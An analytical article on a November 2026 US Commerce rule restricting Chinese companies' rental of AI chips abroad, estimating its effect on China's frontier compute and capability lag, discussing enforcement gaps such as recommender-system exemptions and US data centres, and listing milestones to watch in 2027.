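On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad. The rule took effect three days later. According to ChinaTalk, it requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Training a frontier model takes at least thousands of chips. Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences.

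The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though American buyers are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments monthly. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the four Asian countries had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. A third part restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign chip factories such as TSMC's. Any Chinese design made with a 14-nanometre process or better needs a licence, even if it is for a phone chip.

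ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's compute, down from its April estimate of more than a third. The change comes from a new estimation model and shows how uncertain the share is. In clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, rented chips make up about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks and links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Capacity at these sites and a neighbouring Indonesian one grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s into their own data centres in South-East Asia, but the US government returned the applications without a decision.

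ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese developers reach a given amount of frontier compute than they would have without the rule. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to this delay by the end of 2028. If that relation held throughout, stopping half of the rented compute would delay China by five or six months.

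The delay in capability should be shorter, because algorithms keep improving while Chinese developers wait for chips. With a compute delay of D months, Chinese compute growing by a factor g_c a year and effective compute at the frontier growing 12x, the lag lengthens by

D × ln g_c / ln 12

A delay of 5.5 months therefore adds about two months if Chinese compute grows 2.5x a year, and about three if it grows 4x. An immediate loss of a third of frontier compute would raise the ratio from 16 to 24, which also adds two months.

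### Doubts about enforcement

The rule's scope is the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's model and explains about half the spread in its results. The rule requires no licence for compute that companies use only for commercial recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs a lot of compute to choose videos for its users, and officials would have to check that it didn't use the same chips for language models.

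The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. McGuire, who otherwise called the rule good, told ChinaTalk that until the government closes this gap, Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Johor to Northern Virginia, which has the largest cluster of American data centres. Smugglers could also move to countries that the rule doesn't name.

Chips are already being diverted through existing channels. According to ChinaTalk, the US government has confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department has to enforce the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting. Critics accuse the commerce secretary of stalling earlier action against chip diversion. Officials will decide licence applications case by case, without published criteria. President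 Trump could also trade the rule away in negotiations with China.

### What to watch in 2027

The first reports suggest that the rule matters. According to reports cited by Tom's Hardware, Zhipu has postponed model releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. But the rule can't explain the 18-point difference on Artificial Analysis's index in late November, because developers had trained the models being compared before it took effect.

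One way to track the gap is to see when a Chinese model reaches the 65 points that Claude Fable 5.2 had in late November, on the same version of the index. A lag of 6.5 months would put that in mid-June 2027. If Chinese developers manage it by then despite losing rented chips and much of their access to the outputs of American models, there will be a strong case that efficiency gains narrow the gap.

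A nine-month lag, which is roughly what the formula predicts if the rule works and distillation continues as before, would put it in late August 2027. If distillation stops helping, the predicted lag is about 13 months, or late December 2027. Losing a third of frontier compute as well would make it 15 months, or early 2028. Anthropic credits Chinese progress to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, so it would expect a lag in that range if the US government closed the loopholes and stopped distillation.

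The view that the gap could reverse would gain support if Chinese developers replaced rented Nvidia chips with domestic ones and fell no further behind. The Institute for Progress forecast implies that chips designed outside the United States will supply about 3.1 million H100-equivalents of China's compute in 2027, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of its entire stock in April 2026. But even before the rule, the forecast had China's total growing only 1.9x in the year, while worldwide additions were growing 2.5x.

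The chip restrictions and the defences against distillation came within weeks of each other, so China's overall lag alone won't show which matters more, but differences between Chinese developers might. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, while Zhipu appears to have depended on rented ones, and both face the same defences. If the developers that rented most fall behind the others, compute was probably the tighter limit. If they all slow down about equally, the defences against distillation probably mattered more.
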